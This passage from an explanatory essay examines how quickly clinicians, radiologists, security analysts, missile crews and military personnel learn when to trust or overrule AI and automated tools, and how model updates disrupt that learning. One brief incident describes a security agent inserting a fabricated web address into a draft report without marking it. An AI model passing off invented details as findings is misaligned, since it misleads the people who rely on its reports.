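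The clinicians were probably better than that. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that many were judgement calls. In most, the tool had left something out or gone along with a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician "follows" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan while the patient waits. A fairer comparison would include only the visits in which the clinician and the tool disagreed at first. The review also covered only the longest of the tool's answer formats, which by September accounted for 9% of the visits in which clinicians used the tool.

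Even so, clinicians went ahead with their plans in 362 visits despite helpful advice from the tool about a risk in those plans. That is a lot of under-reliance on a tool that had been in the clinics for at least five months.

### Eleven weeks of red alerts

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge before going on, though she can still keep her plan. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who didn't, from 30 January to 18 April. For the second group, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. (OpenAI, which makes the language model behind the tool, funded the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers.)

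| | Clinicians with alerts, at the start | Clinicians with alerts, at the end | Clinicians without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in which the first check was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Visits in which the last check was still red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at first, 40% at the end |

Penda was changing the tool at the same time, so this may not be due only to clinicians learning to use it. During February, Penda adjusted the prompts and the thresholds for a red alert. The silent alerts help separate the two explanations. If Penda had simply made red alerts rarer, they would have become rarer in both groups, and they didn't.

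Other changes affected only the clinicians who could see the alerts. Early on, the red pop-ups didn't always appear. The system also slowed down when many people were using it, so many clinicians got the advice too late to use it. Penda fixed this by getting the average response time below three seconds.

Then in March Penda started coaching. It told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues, and it chose a champion at each clinic to help the others. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month (which could have been chance) and 13% fewer from March onwards. The improvement therefore combines the effects of a faster tool, better prompts, social pressure and learning, and the study can't separate them.

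The clinicians clearly learned something, because they made fewer mistakes that would trigger a red alert in the first place. They also wrote longer notes, which may have prevented some alerts about missing information. But clinicians can learn to avoid alerts without learning when the alerts are wrong. A clinician who gave in to every red alert, including the mistaken ones, would have scored perfectly on Penda's measure.

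A calibrated clinician would take some red alerts more seriously than others. The independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was red, compared with 34% where it was green. They found errors in the choice of tests at almost the same rate whether the last check of the tests was red (29%) or green (31%). On these figures, a red alert about treatment deserves attention, but one about tests may not. However, clinicians may have resolved the correct alerts about tests and left the mistaken ones, which would produce the same pattern. Checking whether clinicians learned the difference between the two kinds of alert would test calibration better than counting the alerts they cleared.

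Clinicians also varied widely. Among those who left the fewest alerts unresolved, the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from about 20% to zero. Those who left the most unresolved were getting worse again by the end.

The randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 with almost the same tool, but without extra incentives to follow its advice. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family doctors review 1,000 of its red alerts. The panel rated 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. These figures are averages over twelve weeks, so they can't show whether clinicians were improving. They do suggest that coaching contributed a lot to the earlier results, although the two studies measured compliance differently.

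Some clinicians may judge the tool's overall reliability well and still not know which alerts to act on. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong the rest of the time, which fits the panel's ratings well.

### What radiologists say they have learned

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI on chest X-rays for four years. They read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day, or roughly 30,000 over the four years. Several said they had learned through continued use which findings the tool tends to get wrong. They now check those findings more carefully and move faster through the ones it handles well.

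This sounds like people who have learned an error boundary, though their examples were mainly false alarms, such as nipple shadows, ECG leads and bone that the tool had mistaken for disease. A radiologist can recognise these on sight, without waiting for an outcome. The tool's misses are much harder to learn, because if she misses the same finding, nothing on the screen will show it.

Interviews can show that clinicians form beliefs about a tool's errors and how they think those beliefs affect their work, but not whether the beliefs are correct. To test that, researchers would have to ask radiologists to predict the tool's errors on new X-rays and then check the predictions. These interviews also can't show how long the beliefs took to form, because all 11 radiologists had the same four years of experience. The researchers recruited only people who had used the tool for at least three years,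 which also excluded anyone who gave up on it early.

### What reader studies can show

A *reader study*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without AI, can show how reliance varies with experience. Meetschen, Salhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, gave 200 X-rays to four trainee radiologists, each of whom had AI support for half of them. The trainees found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without. The three with 4.5 to 18.5 months of training improved a lot with AI, while the one with 24.5 months hardly improved.

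The AI alone found 93% of the fractures, with about as many false alarms as the trainees had when using it. The trainees must have rejected or overlooked many of its correct findings, which suggests that new users rely too little on such a tool even when it is much better than they are. But only one trainee was experienced, which is far too few to establish a trend.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees assessed 112 breast examinations. Four weeks later, they reviewed the same examinations with the AI's findings and their own first answers, and changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. The researchers acknowledge that a second look might have led to some of these changes without any AI.

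Neither study can measure calibration time, because each gave its readers only one session with AI. Another problem is that cancer was far more common in the study by Ahmadinejad and colleagues than in screening. Each of its four radiologists read 300 cases, of which 60 were cancers. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist would have to read 12,000 mammograms to see 60.

This changes how often a warning is correct. Suppose a tool catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. When 20% of cases are cancers, its warnings are correct 69% of the time (0.18 out of 0.18 + 0.08). In screening, where about 0.5% of cases are cancers, they are correct about 4% of the time (0.0045 out of 0.0045 + 0.0995). A radiologist who became perfectly calibrated during the study would rely far too much on the tool's warnings when she returned to screening.

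### When the clinician's own skill changes

When a clinician should defer to a tool depends on the skill of both, and using the tool may change the clinician's skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help spot polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

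The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study in their report on the Penda trial when they warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills.

A simple case shows why this matters for calibration. A doctor and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the doctor is right with probability q and the tool with probability r, then when they disagree, the tool is right with probability

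r(1 − q) / (r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)).

Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time. A doctor who is right 90% of the time should keep her own answer when they disagree, because the tool is right in only 39% of those cases. If her accuracy falls to 80%, the tool is right in 59% of them and she should defer to it. She was right to learn the habit of overruling the tool, but it now makes her results worse, even though the tool hasn't changed. She may not notice, especially if she rarely works without the tool any more.

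Clinicians' skill can also improve while they use a tool. Penda's clinicians seem to have become better at avoiding mistakes that the tool would flag, which would make them right to overrule it more often. Whether her skill improves or declines, a clinician has to keep track of changes in both the tool's reliability and her own, and the colonoscopy study suggests that her own could shift within three months.

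### How much can a clinician learn in eleven weeks?

Clinicians can change how they respond to a tool within weeks. At Penda, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell by about half during the eleven weeks of the first study, mostly after the coaching began. But use of the first version was still growing after eight months. These figures don't show when clinicians became good at telling right advice from wrong, so they don't measure calibration time.

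The typical clinician with the tool had 395 visits in the study. If 40% of those visits produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, as in the later trial, she would have seen six or seven bad alerts, which could have concerned the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis or the treatment. She could have learned from this that red alerts are usually sound, but not which kinds aren't.

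A Penda clinician would need about 1,500 visits, or 41 weeks at her pace in the study, to see 25 bad red alerts. Li and Steyvers's participants saw that many errors in nine minutes. The clinician would also have to recognise each bad alert, usually without learning what happened to the patient.

None of these studies followed individual clinicians on an unchanged tool until they stopped getting better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Doing so would require recording, for each clinician and each version of the tool, every piece of advice, what the clinician did with it and whether it was correct. For screening, researchers would also have to wait years for the outcomes.

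The tool would also have to stay the same for that long. Penda's first version lasted about eleven months, not much longer than the 41 weeks. With the second version, clinicians had to decide which interruptions to act on instead of when to ask for advice.

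## How long do analysts and soldiers take?

Analysts can get feedback faster than clinicians, while soldiers usually get less feedback. A credit analyst can compare an AI's estimate with the rating a company later received. A missile crew may serve for years without an engagement that shows whether its system can distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft.

### Credit ratings over three sessions

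*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six longitudinal studies of corporate credit rating by Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues. In each of 30 rounds, participants estimated a company's credit score, saw an AI's estimate and decided whether to change their own. They got feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been.

Over three sessions, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied more on its advice, and their accuracy rose steadily. They were more likely to adjust an estimate when it was far from the AI's, but their final answers stayed anchored to their first estimates. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

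How much this caution costs depends on how good the AI is. Let w be the share of the distance that a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, the best value is

w = s_p² / (s_p² + s_a²),

where s_p and s_a are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's errors and the AI's. Suppose an analyst is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 5. She should move 80% of the way, which would bring her typical error down to 4.5 points. If she moves only 30% of the way, it is 7.2. She would do better to copy the AI's answer every time, with a typical error of 5.

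This may be why participants who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors. It also means their accuracy could have risen without any of them learning which of the AI's estimates to doubt. If the analyst in the example moved 50% of the way towards the AI's estimate for every company instead of 30%, her typical error would fall from 7.2 points to 5.6. She would be right to rely on the AI more, but she would be no more selective about when to rely on it.

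The change in first estimates is harder to interpret. Participants may have learned from the AI how to rate companies, which is useful. But people who learn a task from an AI can also pick up its mistakes, which makes their agreement with it weaker evidence that it is right.

The researchers also tested the effect of giving participants the company's score from the previous year. Participants were much more likely to follow the AI when its estimate was close to that score, and relied on their own judgement when the two conflicted. That makes sense if the old score is independent evidence. But if the AI based its estimate on the old score, their agreement is very little evidence that the estimate is right. An analyst would need to know how the AI works to tell which is the case.

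### Ten months of queries, four months of tickets

Experiments like these give people a steady supply of cases with answers. The best records of how analysts learn in an ordinary job come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and decide which alerts are real attacks.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to a language model over ten months, an average of 69 each, or about seven a month. The analysts used the model mainly to make sense of data and gather context, and made the decisions themselves. Even if an analyst had checked all 69 answers and found no mistakes, the model's true error rate could still be as high as 4.3%, by the rule of three (95% confidence).

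Use also varied widely around the average. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, while a subset of analysts kept using the model. About 31% of queries concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text, so what an analyst learned from one kind of query may not have helped with another. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes plans for a follow-up on how the analysts' use changes over two years.

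*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller group in more detail. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security centre for 14 months and built an AI agent, the Companion, to help with the work. Given an alert, it searches the centre's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst decides what to file and signs it. For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to colleagues with at least six months' experience.

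In the first four weeks, the analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion. They didn't accept its written summaries of what other tools had found, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. On 28 May 2026, the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, and use began to rise. Over the last four weeks on record, the analysts ran 48% of the centre's tickets through the Companion, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

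The analysts took about three months to go from almost no use of the tool to habitual use. But the biggest increase in use followed a change that made the tool's work easy to check, which suggests that the first month's delay had little to do with how much experience the analysts needed.

Habitual use isn't calibration, of course. Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's draft with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets. Analysts kept some or all of the text in 98 of them. They were more selective about the verdicts:

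| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed it as benign | Analyst left it uncertain | Analyst closed it as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts often had good reason to overrule the Companion. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that they closed as benign had the same cause, a kind of network tunnel that students commonly set up on their own devices. The analysts knew from doing the job, rather than from using the Companion, that these tunnels were ordinary at a university. The Companion had no source with that information. This suggests that operators who know their work well can find some of a new tool's weaknesses quickly.

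They also noticed at least some of its mistakes. In one report, the Companion included a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its searches. The draft didn't mark the address as invented, but the analyst caught the error by asking where it had come from.

The first row of the table is more worrying because the analysts agreed with every benign verdict and nobody independently checked whether those verdicts were right. If an analyst mistakes a harmless event for an attack, someone investigates and finds nothing, but if she closes a real attack as harmless, she may not hear about it for months, or ever. Even if all 38 benign verdicts were correct, by the rule of three, up to 8% of such verdicts could still be missed attacks.

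*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners, who were becoming less worried about false alarms and more worried about attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models.

The Companion also kept changing as the researchers added screenshots, revised its standard instructions in July, and let analysts write their own. Analysts typically filed drafts almost unchanged when the drafts came from their own instructions (the median text similarity between draft and filed version was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions). This made the tool more useful, but analysts who rewrite the instructions may also change where it fails, and then have to relearn its weaknesses.

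The analysts also had few cases to learn from. The heaviest user ran 42 tickets through the Companion, nearly all in the nine weeks after the screenshots arrived. At that rate, reaching 150 would take about 32 weeks. Most of the centre's analysts are students who stay for one or two years, and they got access only after at least six months. Two of the six who used the Companion left during the study, one a week after getting access.

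### What six months with Claude is worth

Much larger datasets exist, but they contain less information about each person. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, analysed about a million conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than everyone else to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when they also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

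This could be evidence that people get better at using AI with practice. But the data come from a single week and compare different people, and some of those who did badly will have given up. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 70% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and nobody improves. The newcomers' average is 65%. If half of the weaker group quits within six months, the average among those who remain is 66.7%. If the whole weaker group quits, it is 70%, which is 5 points above the newcomers' average without any learning. Controlling for the task wouldn't remove this effect, because some people are better than others at the same task. Anthropic acknowledges that dropout, or early adopters being more technical, could explain part of the difference.

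Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so it may have counted a plausible wrong answer as a success if the user accepted it. A calibrated user would have pushed back on such an answer.

A higher success rate doesn't show better calibration either, since users can succeed more often just by describing tasks more clearly. Perhaps the more relevant finding is that longer-standing users were more likely to work through several drafts with Claude and less likely to hand it a whole task, although Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might delegate more. People who have seen a model fail may well want to supervise it more closely, but experienced users may also just bring it harder work, which needs more drafts.

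A comparison of two groups can't show when the improvement happened either. If practice explains the gap, users might have made most of the improvement in their first week or only after several months.

Anthropic collected the conversations as it released Claude Opus 4.6, three months after Opus 4.5, so anyone with six months' experience had started before either model was released. If these users had learned something that helped them succeed, at least some of it was still useful after the models changed. It could have been general skill, such as knowing what background to include in a request. The figures don't show whether knowledge of where a particular model fails also stayed useful.

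### Two aircraft over Iraq

Soldiers' mistakes with automation are rarer but can do far more harm. Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

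John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human factors behind the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Later, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the reported missile and found the F-18 instead.

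Over-reliance contributed to both shootdowns. In the second, the officer also either didn't know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do in that mode, so he was wrong about how the system would behave as well as how accurate it was. The standby procedure was new, so the crews had little time to learn how it worked in practice.

Hawley blames much of this on the Army's response to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles made commanders overconfident in the automatic mode. The Army put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less. It wanted crews to trust the system without question, and it trained them mostly in fixed drills so they could pass certification and join the rota. A crew can become very good at such drills without learning to recognise when the system has misidentified something in the air.

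After 2003, the Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to check its classifications, and it added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that routine personnel moves still took operators out of the job before they became truly proficient. When the Army tested software upgrades, crews still made the same sort of mistakes if events departed from the script.

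Hawley doesn't say how many hours or months an operator needs, only that training fell short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complex job. This implies that calibration took longer than a typical posting. A Patriot crew's posting could end before they had calibrated to the system, even if the software never changed, much as the university's student analysts could graduate before they had learned to use the Companion.

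*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another reading of the 2003 shootdowns, arguing that how militaries buy and develop software contributes to accidents. Hawley partly agrees, since he complains that the Army tests its systems with real operators only when it is too late to redesign them. If the screen gave a crew no sign that a track was false, experience would not have helped them spot it.

But a crew can be well calibrated without spotting every error. If the crews had known that the automatic mode sometimes mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, they could have used it less and asked for confirmation when they had time. An Army board concluded that the evidence available at the time was enough to call off the second engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US rules required human control over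 the system's fire throughout, but Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### Why exercises teach so little about combat

The Army could in principle have let crews learn Patriot's error boundary in peacetime, but exercises contain the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a system detects 99% of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. In an exercise with ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft, nearly every alarm would be correct, and a crew would see an average of one false alarm in 1,000 such exercises. In a war with ten missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, the same system would produce about ten correct alarms and two false ones, so about one alarm in six would be for a friendly aircraft.

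These invented numbers illustrate a real effect. If exercises include too few friendly aircraft, crews who learn well from them can come away trusting the alarms too much. Test sets with too many cancers can mislead radiologists in the same way.

Ordinary duty has the opposite problem, because almost nothing happens. A crew that watches empty skies for a year gains thousands of hours with the system but no engagements. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through almost 24 hours of boredom before a minute of panic. Hawley answered that people are bad at this, and that long periods without trouble tend to make them less careful. An uneventful year shows only that the system hasn't fired at anything while the skies were quiet, though it may feel like evidence that the system is reliable.

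Simulators can supply the missing engagements, but only the kinds that trainers think to include. The Army can now train soldiers to avoid the mistakes of 2003, but it could hardly have done so before anyone understood that a false missile track, a standby procedure and an ambiguous order could combine to bring down an F-18. Hawley points out that extreme situations, when a human is most needed, are the hardest to train for.

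Operators get few cases to learn from in war. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents among Patriot's 11 engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003, or 18%. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. The engagements were also spread across several units, so most operators could learn about them only second-hand.

Such lessons don't always get through, either. Hawley mentions stories of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and similar incidents in later tests. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. Twelve years later, a member of the team that investigated the shootdowns told him he had predicted everything that happened. So some of the feedback that crews needed existed, but the Army didn't use it to change how they trained.

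### Does knowing about AI in general help?

Soldiers who can't learn enough about a particular system before they need it would benefit if general experience with AI made them better at judging any system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and, except in a control condition, could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

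Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from quiz answers, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about the right amount.

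If individuals go through the same stages, a little experience with AI could make operators worse before more experience makes them better. But Horowitz and Kahn tested each person only once, so they compared different people rather than tracking how anyone changed with experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the evidence for the top of the scale is also thin. Switching is also not the same as over-reliance, because people can switch to right advice as well as wrong. An expert who switches less often may have become better at judging advice or may have just become more stubborn.

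A later study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), distinguishes right advice from wrong. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In an analysis limited to trials in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

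Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing would be a good habit in real life, but it didn't help the cadets here because the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did (44% and 45% of trials), and conclude that whatever protects cadets from over-reliance doesn't correct under-reliance. This result is much weaker than it looks, because the percentages seem to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. They are based on 516 trials, which is close to the expected total with AI advice (236 cadets × five easier rounds × 44% ≈ 519).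 Counting trials with no reason to switch as rejections would make both groups look far more resistant to good advice than they were.

The lower rate of over-reliance is more convincing, but its cause isn't clear. The cadets' study of AI and military decision-making may explain it, but they were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%). The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference. However, they tested the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. Michael Horowitz also told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military as a whole.

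### Officers who hesitate

Serving personnel may be more reluctant to follow AI than the Patriot case suggests. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the evidence.

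This contradicts the common fear that officers will approve whatever an AI recommends. But the experiment compared two sources of information, not right and wrong recommendations. Hesitating over the AI's information would be good calibration if it were less reliable than the officers', but under-reliance if it were just as reliable. Extra detail brought approval of AI-based strikes level with the others, which is an improvement only if the AI's information was reliable enough to justify it.

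Patriot crews and these participants also faced very different decisions. A crew defending itself against an incoming missile has seconds to act and may die if it waits, while someone considering a strike can usually decline with little personal risk. People might therefore over-rely on one military system and under-rely on another, and experience with one could be a poor guide to the other. Shereshevsky (2026) stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research into when soldiers rely on AI more or less.

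Shereshevsky also suggests that an AI system could produce 50 targets in a day, where human analysts might identify 100 in a year. An officer who reviewed them all would see 150 recommendations in three days, enough to satisfy the rule of three. But the rule counts only cases in which she learns whether the system was right, and she may never find out who was in a building that was struck or whether a target she declined was real.

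## What does an update do to what operators have learned?

When a developer replaces a system, some of what an operator knows about its errors stops being true, even if the new version is better.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a classifier that predicts hospital readmissions and is at first right about 95% of patients. After using it for a year, a doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she keeps accepting the classifier's advice about elderly patients and takes the wrong action for some of them.

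Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and the new classifier makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, so it is wrong about one in ten of them. If she checked its advice on every elderly patient, she would have a 95% chance of finding an error within the first 29, or about 145 patients overall. But she has little reason to check, because she learned over a year that she didn't need to.

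She may also keep overriding the classifier where it used to fail. Suppose she had learned to recognise all 50 of the old version's errors, which the new version has fixed. If she thinks those cases through again and gets them right, she loses only time. But if she rejects the advice out of habit, she turns 50 right answers into wrong ones. Adding the new version's 20 errors, which she accepts, she makes 70 wrong decisions, while the classifier alone would have made 20.

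### Compatible updates

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if the new version still supports older software that depends on it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to people. Let h₁(x) be the old version's recommendation in case x, and h₂(x) the new version's. A(x, u) is true if u is the right action in that case, and m(x) is again true if the operator trusts the system on it. An update is *locally compatible* with the operator's mental model if, for every x,

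m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever the operator trusted the system and it was right, it is still right. An update is *globally compatible* if the same holds whether or not the operator trusted the system:

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

If a new version starts giving wrong advice about dialysis patients, a doctor who always rechecks that advice loses little, but a colleague who trusts it will be misled. The update could be locally compatible for the first doctor but not for the second. Developers can rarely make a separate version for each operator, so the global definition is more practical, and an unqualified "compatible update" means a globally compatible one.

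Operators' old habits remain safe after a compatible update, but their beliefs about the system can be wrong. If the new version fixes errors on younger patients and a doctor keeps overriding it on those patients, she relies on it too little. Participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment relied too little on an aid that had become perfect. Operators therefore still have something to learn after a compatible update, but they can learn it without being surprised by new errors.

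Few real updates are fully compatible, so Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

In the example, the old classifier gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 980. If the new classifier's 20 errors are all in cases the old one got right, both versions are right in 930 cases and the score is 930/950, or 0.98. The score is then nearly perfect even though everything the doctor knew about where the classifier fails is out of date.

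Bansal and colleagues write that the score will be 0 if all the errors are new, but this doesn't follow from their formula. To score 0, the new version would have to fail on all of the 950 cases the old version got right. If a₁ is the old version's accuracy and e₂ is the new version's error rate, the score can't fall below 1 − e₂/a₁, which is 0.979 here. A very accurate new version will therefore score close to 1 wherever its errors fall.

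For an operator, it may be more useful to know what share of the new version's errors are new:

a₁ × (1 − C) / e₂.

In the example, this figure is 0.95 × (20/950) / 0.02 = 1, or 100%. It is the share of the remaining errors that would surprise someone who knew the old version perfectly, whereas the score is the share of safe cases that stayed safe.

### A more accurate Marvin and lower scores

Bansal and colleagues used the Marvin game to test the effect of updates. Players again earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for pressing "compute". Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. Someone who knew exactly when to override it would have earned an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round.

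The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- For one group, its errors followed the same rule as before.
- For another, the rule became narrower. Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it, which makes the update compatible.
- For the third, the new rule covered some objects that Marvin used to get right.

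The compatible update raised workers' scores. The incompatible one lowered them below the scores of workers who had no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance dropped after the update, then levelled off again as workers learned the new rule.

The payments help explain why the drop outweighed the improvement. The table shows a worker's expected earnings per round after the update, assuming the incompatible version errs only on objects the old version got right.

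| Worker's beliefs | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Still follows the old rule | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Has learned the new rule | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

A worker who never noticed the update would lose nothing compared with before if it was compatible, but almost everything if it was incompatible. Even a worker who learned the incompatible update's new rule perfectly would gain only 0.2 cents a round.

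The result also depends on how long the game lasted. If relearning took 40 rounds and cost a worker an average of 1.5 cents a round, the total loss would be 60 cents. Gaining 0.2 cents a round after that, the worker would need another 300 rounds to earn it back, but the game ended 75 rounds after the update. The experiment shows that an incompatible update can do harm at first, but if the new version stayed in use long enough, its gains could still make up for the early losses.

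Relearning would also take much longer with a more reliable tool. In the 75 rounds after the update, each worker had about 11 of Marvin's errors to learn from. A doctor whose tool is wrong 2% of the time would need about 560 cases to see that many.

### Why retraining moves the errors

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, and a small neural network. The accuracy figures below are the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

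| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

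Every model improved after the update, but each also got wrong at least 24% of the cases it had previously gotten right. For the logistic regression on mortality, the figure was 60%.

That last result is strange, because if the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would equal the new version's accuracy. So unless the new mortality model was right less than 40% of the time, it did worse on the cases the old one got right than on the cases it got wrong. Retraining may have changed something basic, such as how readily the model predicted death. Two hundred examples is also very little to start from, and a hospital tool trained on far more data would probably change less.

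The errors move because standard training takes no account of the previous version. It minimises a loss, which for each case is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, called *dissonance*, which is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right:

new loss = L + λ × D, where D = L if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong.

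A mistake then counts 1 + λ times as much if the old version got the case right. With λ = 1, giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss if the old version got the case wrong, and 1.39 if it got the case right.

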